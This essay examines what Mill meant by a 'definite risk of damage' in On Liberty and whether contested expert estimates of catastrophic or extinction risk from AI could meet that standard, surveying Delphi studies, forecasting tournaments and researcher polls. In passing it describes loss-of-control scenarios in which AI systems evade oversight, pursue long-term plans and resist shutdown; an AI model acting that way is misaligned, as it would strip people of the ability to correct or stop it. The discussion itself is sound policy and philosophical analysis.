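# Mill's "definite risk of damage" and disputed catastrophic risks from AI

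## The passage in On Liberty and the question about AI

*On Liberty* (1859) is an essay by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill on how much power society may rightly use over its members. In the fourth chapter, during an argument about drunkards and debtors, Mill writes that society no longer has to leave a person's conduct alone when it involves "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to others. Governments now face a version of this problem with artificial intelligence. Some researchers believe that the most capable AI systems could cause deaths on an enormous scale, while others put the chance close to zero, and their estimates differ by factors of ten to a hundred or more. Whether such a disputed risk counts as definite depends in part on what Mill was arguing in that passage.

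### The liberty principle

Mill begins by observing that elected government does not by itself make people free. Those who hold power in a democracy are often not the people subject to it, and a majority can oppress a minority much as a king can. It can do so by passing laws or by making life miserable for anyone who departs from the prevailing opinion. Mill thinks the second is more formidable than many kinds of political oppression because it "leaves fewer means of escape".

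Mill limits both by the liberty principle, which later writers usually call the harm principle. Under it, society may use power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to compel him. Mill exempts children and, in a passage that reads badly today, whole societies that he considers too backward for free discussion. He gives up any appeal to abstract rights and rests the principle on utility, by which he means the permanent interests of human beings who are capable of improvement. He therefore has to explain why the benefits of freedom outweigh its drawbacks.

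Mill later calls the protected side of the line the province of liberty. It covers conduct that affects only the person himself, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Society has no authority to punish this conduct, whether by law or by organised disapproval. Mill adds that by "only himself" he means "directly, and in the first instance", since anything that affects a man may affect others through him. He postpones his reply to the objection this raises until a later chapter, and the clause about definite risk is part of that reply.

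### The objection, and Mill's answer

Mill states the objection in full in Chapter IV. "No person is an entirely isolated being", he has his critic say, and nobody can do himself serious or permanent harm without also harming people near him. A man who squanders his property hurts those who lived on it and leaves the community a little poorer. A man who ruins his health or his mind becomes a burden on his friends and can no longer do the services he owes to his fellow citizens. Even where he does no direct harm, he sets a bad example. The critic adds that society protects children from their own incapacity and should do the same for adults who are just as incapable. On this view, the law should suppress gambling, drunkenness and idleness as far as it practically can, and public opinion should police the rest.

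The objection that every act affects other people threatens Mill's whole principle. If it is right, no act falls outside "harm to others", and society may regulate whatever it likes.

Mill admits that the damage a person does to himself may seriously affect his family and, to a lesser degree, society at large. If a man drinks or spends until he cannot pay his debts or support his children, Mill says, he deserves blame and perhaps punishment, but for the breach of duty to his creditors and family, not for the extravagance. He would be equally to blame, Mill adds, if he had put the family's money into the most prudent of investments. Mill also cites George Barnwell, the apprentice in a well-known eighteenth-century play who murdered his uncle to get money for his mistress. Barnwell would still have been hanged if he had wanted the money to set himself up in business. Mill also thinks that a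 man whose bad habits grieve his family deserves reproach for unkindness, and would deserve it for an innocent habit that caused as much pain.

The reasoning extends to duties that a person owes to everyone. "No person ought to be punished simply for being drunk", Mill writes, but society should punish a soldier or a policeman who is drunk on duty. The drunk policeman has made himself unfit for a definite task that the public relies on him to do.

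Mill then generalises that whenever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public, the case leaves "the province of liberty" and enters "that of morality or law". He includes the words "in short", so he means the sentence to sum up the cases he has just gone through.

Mill names the public as well as the individual as a possible victim. The debtor's creditors can be identified, but the drunk policeman may have harmed nobody in particular by the end of his shift, and Mill still finds him guilty of a "social offence". A danger spread over a whole population therefore does not fall outside the clause merely because its victims cannot be identified in advance.

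The other detail is the phrase "morality or law", which covers two kinds of sanction. Earlier in the chapter Mill says that some acts hurt other people without violating any of their established rights, and that opinion may justly punish such acts though the law may not. Opinion punishes when people set out to make an offender suffer for what he has done to others. Avoiding a fool's company or warning friends against him is not punishment in this sense, and the fool has no ground for complaint, because these are the natural results of his faults. A case that leaves the province of liberty may therefore end in a criminal court or only in public blame. Once a case has left it, society has the right to consider interfering, but this does not by itself give society a reason to interfere.

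The next sentence describes injury on the other side of the boundary, which Mill calls "merely contingent" or "constructive", a lawyer's word for something imputed rather than directly observed. Society suffers this kind of injury from conduct that breaches no specific duty to the public and does no perceptible hurt to any "assignable individual" except the agent. For example, a man with no dependants and no debts who drinks at home every evening will probably do less for his country than he might have done. Mill grants that this is a loss, but says that society can bear it "for the sake of the greater good of human freedom".

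He gives several reasons for thinking this trade-off fair. Society has already had each citizen's whole childhood to teach prudence. A bad example usually shows its painful consequences too, so it should warn more people than it tempts. He thinks the strongest argument is that when the majority meddles in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He trusts the majority more on questions of duty to others, because there people only have to judge how a practice would affect themselves.

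Mill was arguing against the prohibition of alcohol. He reports that one English colony and nearly half of the United States had banned alcoholic drink, and that an association called the Alliance was campaigning for a similar law in Britain. In a published correspondence with the politician Lord Stanley, the Alliance's secretary had claimed that the drink trade invaded his "social rights". He said it stirred up disorder, which threatened his security, and profited from misery that he then paid taxes to relieve. These are diffuse harms to others, and a loose reading of the liberty principle would count them all as grounds for restricting the trade. Mill calls this theory of social rights monstrous because it gives each citizen a right to have every other citizen behave exactly as he ought, and "there is no violation of liberty which it would not justify".

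The distinction between definite and contingent injury allows Mill to reject the secretary's claim and still hold that the policeman should be punished. He concedes that selling drink, unlike drinking it, is a social act, since all trade is, but he objects to prohibition on behalf of the buyer.

### Catastrophic AI risk and the state

The present dispute is about sellers, or at least makers. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the term by computation, applying it to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The question is whether a government may restrain such companies, for instance by delaying a release or forbidding certain kinds of training, because of what their models might do.

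Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause, or help to cause, mass death or a comparable loss. There is no agreed threshold. The California Legislature sets one at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Only a "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident counts.

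Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set far higher thresholds when they asked 272 experts about catastrophic outcomes. Their examples were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The two financial thresholds differ by a factor of 100, and the two death thresholds by a factor of more than 10,000. A percentage for "catastrophic risk" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which of these events it describes.

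Extinction risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, reports the probability respondents gave to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. An accident could kill a million people without coming close to either outcome, so a person can consistently think catastrophe fairly likely and extinction very unlikely.

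Much of the worry about extinction concerns loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. For this to happen, according to the international report as summarised by the legal blog Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, systems would have to become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

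To put a probability on one of these events is to say, as a number, how much one expects it within some period. The period matters as much as the event. Saeri and colleagues asked about the next five years, while in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* one version of the extinction question specified the next hundred years and another set no date at all. Some probabilities summarise a record. An insurer who quotes a price to a driver has the accidents of thousands of similar drivers to count. Nobody has a record of AI ending humanity, so a figure for that event is a subjective probability: it states how strongly a person expects the thing, whatever his grounds. Saeri and colleagues are careful on this point. They describe their numbers as a summary of expert belief, as distinct from calibrated frequencies. (A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the events to which he gives a 10%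 chance, about one in ten happens.)

A state cares about these numbers because they can reverse a decision. Suppose a new model could cause an accident that would kill a million people, and a government could remove that danger entirely by holding the model back for a year. If the accident has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, and almost any delay seems worthwhile. At 0.1%, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, and the good the model might do in that year, in medicine for example, becomes a serious reason not to delay. At one in a million, the expected loss is a single life. These figures are invented, but real estimates of extinction risk vary at least as widely as the three probabilities.

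Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, concede that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk arrives, it may be too late to act. But they argue, partly on grounds of method and partly on grounds of legitimacy, that the existing estimates should play no part in public policy. A government that limits freedom must be able to explain why to the people affected, and it should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a restriction on open models, which developers release for anyone to download and adapt. Companies and individuals who would benefit from those models could fairly ask what the forecast is based on.

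*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, takes the opposite view, concluding that the worst case with AI is bad enough to justify regulation without conclusive evidence of the threat. It draws on the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes for dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor could find support in Mill's refusal to let society punish people for conjectural injuries, while defenders of regulation could point out that he put risk of damage next to damage itself.

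Mill wrote about drink and debt, so applying the clause to AI is an inference by later readers, and it doesn't fit exactly. His drinker endangers himself first and other people through himself, whereas a dangerous model would threaten millions who never had any dealings with the company that built it. The developer's case therefore looks easier to bring under the liberty principle than the drinker's, but uncertainty about the danger makes it harder in another respect. Everyone in Mill's England knew what a drunk policeman was likely to do or fail to do. In the chapter, Mill gives no figure for how probable a damage must be, and no advice for a society whose best-informed members disagree about whether the danger is real.

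## What Mill meant by a "definite" risk

Mill never explains what makes a risk "definite", and the word could mean at least three things. On the specificity reading, a risk is definite when one can say what harm it threatens, whom it threatens, or what duty somebody has breached. On the evidence reading, it is definite when somebody has shown that it exists, on grounds that others can inspect. On the likelihood reading, it is definite when it is probable enough.

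Often all three give the same answer. If surveyors find a widening crack in a dam above a village, anyone can say who would drown, other surveyors can measure the crack, and the dam may well fail. In other cases they differ. A fortune-teller who announces that a certain man will drown on Tuesday is very specific but has no evidence. A life insurer has excellent evidence that some of its customers will die this year, but cannot say which. An engineer may have conclusive evidence that a dam has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

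### Particular duties and particular people

Two sentences before the clause, Mill describes a person who makes himself unable to perform "some definite duty incumbent on him to the public". Here "definite" plainly means specified. The policeman has to do certain things at certain hours, whereas nobody can say exactly what a citizen must do to be generally useful. It would be odd for Mill to use the word in a different sense about fifty words later, in a sentence he offers as a summary.

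Mill also mentions "definite damage" in this clause, before he mentions risk. Damage that has already happened is not more or less probable, so "definite" cannot mean "likely" there. "Specified" fits the duty, the damage and the risk equally well. "Ascertained" is another possible meaning and would suit the evidence reading, but it fits awkwardly with a duty.

Near the start of the same paragraph, Mill says that conduct stops being a man's own affair when it leads him to violate "a distinct and assignable obligation". An obligation is assignable when one can say who owes it and to whom, as with a debtor who owes his tailor forty pounds. Mill uses the word again when he describes the injuries that society must put up with, which are those that hurt no "assignable individual" except the agent.

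That sentence about tolerable injuries covers only conduct that breaches no specific duty to the public and causes no perceptible hurt to a particular person. Failing either condition is enough to exclude conduct. The debtor's is excluded because he has hurt his tailor, and the drunk policeman's because he has failed in a specific duty, even if nobody can point to a citizen who is worse off.

### Constructive injury

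Mill called the tolerable kind of injury "constructive". English lawyers used that word when courts treated a case as belonging to a legal category even though one of the usual elements was missing. For example, courts of equity could find constructive fraud where a trustee had bought the trust's property for himself, even if nobody could show that he meant to deceive.

Constructive treason had a worse reputation. A statute of 1351 made it treason to plot the king's death, and judges stretched it to cover people who had plotted something else, by arguing that the king's death would probably follow. In 1794 the government used similar reasoning to try Thomas Hardy, a London shoemaker who had helped plan a convention for parliamentary reform. The prosecution argued that the convention would try to force its will on the government, that the king would be bound to resist, and that his resistance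 would endanger his life, but the jury acquitted Hardy.

Mill does not mention these doctrines, so the connection rests on his choice of word, but it fits his argument well. The solitary drinker's injury to his country has to be inferred, by reasoning that he drinks, that he therefore works less, and that the country is therefore poorer than it might have been. Mill grants that the loss is real, but he finds no duty that the drinker has broken and no other person whom he has hurt. If adults are to be punished for neglecting themselves, Mill would rather society did it openly for their own good than on the pretext of protecting benefits "which society does not pretend it has a right to exact".

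His other word for this class, "contingent", slightly supports the likelihood reading. A contingent event may or may not happen, so perhaps Mill was setting these injuries aside because they are uncertain. But he offers the two words as alternatives, and he describes the class in terms of duties and hurt to individuals, without mentioning probability.

### Grounds that other people can inspect

The evidence reading relies mainly on the phrase "perceptible hurt". A hurt is perceptible when someone other than the sufferer can detect it. Riley (1998) bases his whole account in *Mill on Liberty* on this idea, defining harm as "perceptible damage" that a person suffers against his wishes. His examples include physical injury, confinement, financial loss, a damaged reputation and a broken promise. The definition excludes mere dislike, so a man who is very upset by his neighbour's religion has not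 been harmed, because he has no loss that he could show to a court.

There is more support elsewhere in the book. In a footnote discussed in Ben Saunders's *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Mill lets people defend the killing of tyrants as a matter of ethical conviction. He would allow the punishment of someone who instigates such a killing, but only if "an overt act has followed" and the prosecution can establish at least a "probable connexion" between the act and the instigation. Mill also warns, as Glod reports in *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle*, that governments are far more likely to abuse their power to prevent crime than their power to punish it. People can misuse almost any freedom, so a government that may act on the remotest chance of harm could restrict almost anything. Requiring it to show its evidence would be an obvious safeguard.

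Good evidence does not make a risk definite, however. Mill's critic in chapter IV argues that people have "tried and condemned" vices such as gambling and drunkenness "from the beginning of the world until now", and that after enough time such a truth must count as established. Mill does not object that this experience is too limited, and he even relies on it when he argues that a bad example warns more people than it tempts. The critic is talking here about harm to the drinker, but Mill treats the loss to society in the same way. He accepts that it is real and refuses to let society punish anyone for it.

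Mill does not say whether a risk can be definite when the evidence for it is poor, because the question does not arise in his examples. Nobody in 1859 doubted, for instance, that a policeman who was drunk on duty would do his job badly. Mill probably took good evidence for granted, and in *A System of Logic* he set out strict views about what entitles anyone to state a probability. But he does not argue in the chapter that "definite" refers to the evidence for a risk.

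### How likely the damage must be

The best passage for the likelihood reading is in chapter V, where Mill restates his principle and says that only "damage, or probability of damage" to the interests of others can justify society's interference. He uses "probability" here where he had used "definite risk" a chapter earlier. In chapter I he says that conduct must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else" before society may try to deter it, and in Victorian English "calculated to" often meant only "likely to". Riley follows these passages when he says that conduct concerns other people if it harms them directly or carries "a reasonable probability" of doing so.

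None of this shows that the probability must be high. In the chapter V passage, Mill warns that although only damage or its probability can justify interference, damage does not always justify it. His example is the losers in a competitive examination, whose loss is certain but whom society still has no business protecting. He explains what may count as a reason for interfering, but does not indicate how probable the damage has to be.

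Two cases, with invented figures, are hard to reconcile with the likelihood reading. A policeman gets drunk on duty on a quiet night, when there is one chance in 500 that anybody will need him. A spendthrift with no family and no creditors is running through his inheritance, and there is a 60% chance that he will end up on public relief. Mill would punish the policeman but leave the spendthrift alone. He makes no exception for quiet nights, and it is hard to imagine him accepting one as a defence. Riley reads him the same way on the spendthrift, treating the cost to the taxpayer when self-indulgence ends in dependence as a merely contingent injury. In chapter V Mill does allow the law to punish idleness in someone who is already living on public support, so society may act once the spendthrift is on relief, but not because of the 60% chance that he will end up there.

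Someone who favours the likelihood reading could object that the size of the loss matters as well as its probability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the policeman's absence would cost a householder £50 and that the spendthrift's relief would cost the parish £100. The expected loss is then £0.10 for the policeman and £60 for the spendthrift, so the man Mill spares causes 600 times the expected loss of the man he punishes. The figures would change if the policeman were needed to stop a murder, but Mill does not consider which crimes are common on the policeman's beat.

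A better objection is that laws deal with types of conduct, so, as Saunders points out, the law may have to prohibit every action of a type even though some turn out to be harmless. One drunk policeman on a quiet night rarely matters, but 500 of them could expect about one call a night between them, which is a good reason for the rule. But the same reasoning counts much more heavily against spendthrifts. Out of 500 like the one described, about 300 would end up on relief. Considering the cases in bulk therefore widens the gap that defenders of the likelihood reading have to explain.

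So a risk can be definite without being probable, or the reverse. The policeman had accepted a post with specific duties, while the spendthrift had not promised anyone that he would stay solvent.

### When nobody has a special duty

Mill also discusses a dangerous man who holds no office and has broken no promise. In chapter V, he says that getting drunk is "a crime against others" for a person whom drink makes violent. Glod explains that Mill would allow special legal restrictions on drinking by people who have committed crimes while drunk, and compares these people with drunk drivers. Someone who drinks and then drives exposes others to more danger than someone who drinks the same amount at home.

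Suppose, again with invented figures, that one man hits somebody on half of the evenings when he gets drunk, and another does so on one such evening in ten thousand. Both threaten the same injury to whoever is near them, and the evidence about each is equally good. They differ only in how likely they are to hit someone, so that likelihood must decide whether Mill would restrict them. He surely means to restrict the first man. If he also meant to restrict the second, he would have to restrict almost everyone who drinks, since hardly anybody is certain never to hit anyone.

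Both men have a duty not to hit people, but drinking alone does not breach it. A man might also have a duty not to get drunk if drinking makes him too dangerous to others, but what counts as too dangerous is again a question of likelihood.

Riley says that merely drinking poses no risk to others beyond their dislike of it. Drinking becomes society's concern, he says, when something separate goes with it, and he gives two examples. One is a tendency to harm other people, which covers the violent man, and the other is a duty the drinker has voluntarily taken on, which covers the policeman.

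In his best-known example of dangerous speech, Mill says that people should be free to publish in the press the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that society may punish a speaker who says the same thing to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. One possible explanation is that violence is much more likely outside the house. Miller, in *The Place of “The Liberty of Thought and Discussion” in On Liberty*, instead explains the difference by who is responsible for the harm. Newspaper readers can think before they act, so they are responsible if they riot, whereas a mob in that state cannot deliberate, which makes the speaker responsible for the riot. On this account, Mill cares about responsibility as well as probability, and a rise in probability that works through other people's free choices may not count against the speaker at all.

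Mill gives no figure between one evening in two and one in ten thousand, and nothing else in the book lets a reader work one out.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

In chapter I, Mill permits society to use power only to prevent harm, but in chapter IV he mentions both damage and the risk of damage. One way to reconcile these passages is to say that exposing people to a definite risk harms them. Another is to say that the risk is not itself a harm, but society may act on it because doing so prevents harm. Mill's interpreters disagree on this.

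Miller takes the clause as Mill's definition of harm. He says harm is a term of art in the book, meaning definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to somebody's interests. Interests here are things that are valuable to people whatever their aims in life, such as health, property and security. Miller credits the scholar John Rees with proposing in 1960 that harm is damage to interests, and concedes that Mill never defines harm in this way or any other. Similarly, Jacobson says that an adequate treatment of Mill's conception of harm would have to include dangers that never result in injury. In contrast, Tahzib's *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* states the principle as a permission to interfere with choices that "harm or risk harming others", which suggests that harm and the risk of harm are separate grounds for interference.

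Miller contrasts his definition with a broader one from Piers Norris Turner, which counts any bad effect on another person as a harm, including a busybody's annoyance. He also contrasts it with the narrower definitions of John Gray and David Brink, who limit harm to damage to certain interests or to violations of rights. Miller notes that the liberty principle gives weaker protection when harm is defined more broadly. Mill's discussion of the solitary drinker gives Turner some support, since a loss that society "can afford to bear" sounds like a harm that Mill has weighed and found too small to justify interference. But if every bad effect is a harm, it is hard to see why Mill needs to say that the drinker has broken no specific duty.

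In *Mill on Liberty*, Ten (1980) locates harm mainly in the breach of rules that any society needs to survive, such as those against violence, theft and breaking promises. On this view, a person who violates an assignable obligation has already done harm, which Ten thinks is a reason to consider interfering but doesn't settle whether to interfere. The policeman who is drunk on duty would then have harmed the public even if nothing went wrong that night.

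Saunders can explain why Mill would punish a drunk policeman without finding any harm in the drinking itself. He argues against Mark Tunick's view that Mill allows interference only with the immediate cause of a harm. If a thief breaks into a house while the policeman is drunk, the immediate cause of the loss is presumably the thief, yet Mill punishes the policeman. Saunders also cites an 1868 letter in which Mill asked for tougher enforcement against people who buy stolen goods because, he argued, there could be no professional thieves without them. Saunders admits that Tunick might answer some of this by saying that the policeman directly denies people the protection they had a right to expect. He concludes only that Mill did not confine interference to immediate causes, and leaves open how much further Mill would go.

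Philosophers also ask, independently of Mill, whether risks are themselves harms. Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is risk a harm?* that they are, but adds that this does not by itself settle whether people should be liable or punished for exposing others to unjustified risks. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (*Analysis*, 2021) defines a risk as a probability of harm and explains why the question matters. If an act can be bad only by being bad for somebody, and being at risk is not itself a harm, then one obvious explanation of why it is wrong to put people at risk fails.

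Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the stranger never finds out. If risk is itself a harm, the man has harmed the stranger, and the law punishes him for that. If it is not, the law needs another justification, most likely that punishing people who do this prevents deaths. The second account is easier to accept, because the stranger wakes up no worse off than if the man had stayed at home.

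The choice between these accounts matters less to a government deciding whether to stop something in advance, because either one allows it to take the gun away. But the choice does affect how the government should think about probabilities. If being at risk is itself a harm to the stranger, the risk must be a fact about his situation, like the bullet in one chamber out of six, because another person's opinion about whether he will die does him no damage. When observers give different probabilities, somebody who holds this view has to say whose probability measures the risk. On the other account, the probability is a forecast of how much harm the government will prevent by interfering, so its value depends on how good the forecast is.

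The stranger had also agreed to nothing, which matters on either account. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, argues that Mill should have stated his principle in terms of harm without the victim's consent. He suggests in a note that, for Mill, a person who consents to an act may also consent to what they know it entails. If so, people can accept a danger only if they know about it.

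### How firmly the text supports specificity

The specificity reading fits the chapter best. It gives "definite" the meaning it has two sentences earlier, and it explains why Mill would punish the policeman but not the spendthrift. The chapter strongly supports this reading as an account of what separates definite injuries from constructive ones.

Naming a possible victim is weaker as a complete test of whether a risk is definite. One can name a person and imagine how a neighbour's kettle might kill him, but Mill cannot have meant that the kettle therefore poses a definite risk. A breach of a specific duty is enough, but Mill's example of the violent drinker shows that when there is no such breach, the harm must also be likely to some degree.

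Two of Mill's examples in chapter V, both about parents, fit this reading less well than the policeman example does. *The Three (Four) Criteria of Legitimate Coercion in Mill's Moral Theory*, a draft paper, contrasts them with the narrow wording of chapter IV. Mill calls it a moral crime to bring a child into the world without a fair prospect of food and education. This is not a serious problem for the reading, because the child is a particular victim and its parents have particular duties to it. But he also regards having a large family in an overpopulated country as a serious offence against everyone who lives by labour. Each extra worker lowers wages imperceptibly, the loss is spread over millions of people, and the parents have promised those people nothing. The draft objects that if consequences this uncertain count as harm, the concept becomes too broad for the book's purpose.

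Mill may have forgotten his own distinction, or he may have thought that an injury to a whole class of people could be definite if everyone understood how it came about. Like most economists of his time, he considered it well established that more workers meant lower wages. If he took the second view, evidence matters more to the clause than the examples in chapter IV suggest. This one awkward case does not outweigh the others, but because of it we can't safely say that Mill would never have counted a widely spread loss as definite.

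It also matters which duties count. If every legal duty did, a majority could turn any conduct it disliked into a definite injury by forbidding it. Under a law requiring every adult to remain solvent, for example, the spendthrift would be breaking a specific duty to the public. Ten similarly objects to Rees that if prevailing standards determine what people's interests are, the majority that Mill wanted to restrain gets to decide where liberty ends. Riley answers that the damage must exist independently of any rights the majority chooses to recognise. Mill gives part of the same answer when he denies that society has a right to the drinker's best efforts. He does think that each person owes a fair share of the work of protecting society and its members from injury, and the policeman had taken a job doing that work.

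## How far apart expert estimates of AI catastrophe are

Mill would restrict the violent drinker because drink makes him likely to hit somebody, so the size of the probability matters in a case like his. A magistrate could judge it from the man's past. To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, researchers have had to ask people what they expect, and the answers range from below one in a million to 99.9%. They differ partly because people were answering different questions and partly because people disagree about AI.

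### The next five years

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This one included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

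Each expert rated only the risks they knew something about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. The points an expert gave the top level, which starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, are their probability of catastrophe from that risk.

The highest average was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities". These are abilities, such as deception, weapons design or cyberattack, that could let an AI system cause mass harm through misuse, accident or pursuit of its own goals. That average applies if companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks. It falls to 12% if they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. For AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals, the two averages are about 17% and 9%.

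On the first assumption, 18 of the 24 risks had an average estimate of at least 10%. Adding these up would not show that disaster is nearly certain, because one catastrophe could fall under several headings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

These estimates may be too high. The panel consists of AI risk specialists, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Recruitment may have raised the figures further. The team invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through an open form and professional networks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

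The panel disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Most experts expected middling harm, but they "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, the study's 95% confidence interval for the average estimate is 16.9% to 26.4%, but individual answers must have varied much more. If all 120 panellists who claimed expertise in this category answered, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average) of about 26 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, many experts must have been well under the 21.5% average and a minority far above it.

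The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) offers a rough check on the Delphi figures. The Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would be by 2031. For the experts, that implies a probability of roughly 16% by 2031.

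This figure is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5%, even though it includes events with only 50 deaths and the panel's figure covers only one of 24 risks. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because the Delphi scale also counts intangible harms and losses that build up over five years.

Cybercrime shows how much the second point could matter. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and the Institute's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. At that rate, the total would pass $100 billion by 2029. An expert who blamed AI for most of these losses could assign a high probability to the catastrophic level without expecting any deaths.

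The panellists' written comments suggest that they had very different events in mind. One believed that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and so considered severe harm from dangerous capabilities to be already happening. Another imagined an AI system with access to a laboratory creating a lethal virus while trying to solve a human problem.

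The Institute's panel gave far lower figures for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant by then, and at 1% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

### The rest of the century

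Most of the well-known estimates look further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI for persuading one another. Few of them changed their minds, although they wrote millions of words in the debate. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

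Individual forecasts varied much more than these medians. In the tournament's raw data, one in twenty of the nonzero forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million or lower.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The Institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so the roughly 170-fold gap is little evidence of how common either view is. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) treats the exercise as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

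AI researchers in general fall between these two groups. AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Of the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023, 1,321 answered a question, with no time limit, about the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. AI Impacts worded the question in four ways, and DailyAI reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the version.

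*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the mean estimate for extinction within a hundred years was 14.4%, only slightly below the 16.2% for the question with no time limit. Either the respondents expected any such disaster to come within the century, or they did not think much about the date. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey and repeats a complaint that speculation about the end of humanity distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

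Results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of a Harvard talk a version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean answer before the talk was 50.5%. The study attributes the gap between this audience and AI researchers partly to self-selection, but the question was also slightly different and was asked more than two years later. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and people who consider such a catastrophe nearly impossible rarely make a career of preventing it.

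The estimates of well-known individuals are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99% and reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the probability effectively zero. Yampolskiy's two figures imply a tenfold difference in humanity's chance of escape, 0.1% compared with 1%.

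Language models' estimates vary much less than people's. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right, because developers train their models on much of the same text, so the answers are far from independent.

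### How one person can hold both 20% and 0.4%

*The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many experts give no time frame, and that by "doom" some mean extinction while others mean permanent disempowerment. Estimates can also differ because they depend on different assumptions, or because one report gives a mean and another a median. Comparing several answers from the same group is the best way to see how much these differences matter.

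Estimates vary greatly with the outcome being forecast. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an event by 2050 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

A longer horizon also raises the figure. If progress is slow, the same median rises from 0.08% for 2030 to 2% for 2100, a 25-fold increase. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament rose more steeply, from a 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI by 2030 to 0.38% by 2100. Their 2100 figure more than quadrupled when they assumed that AI as capable as humans would arrive by 2070.

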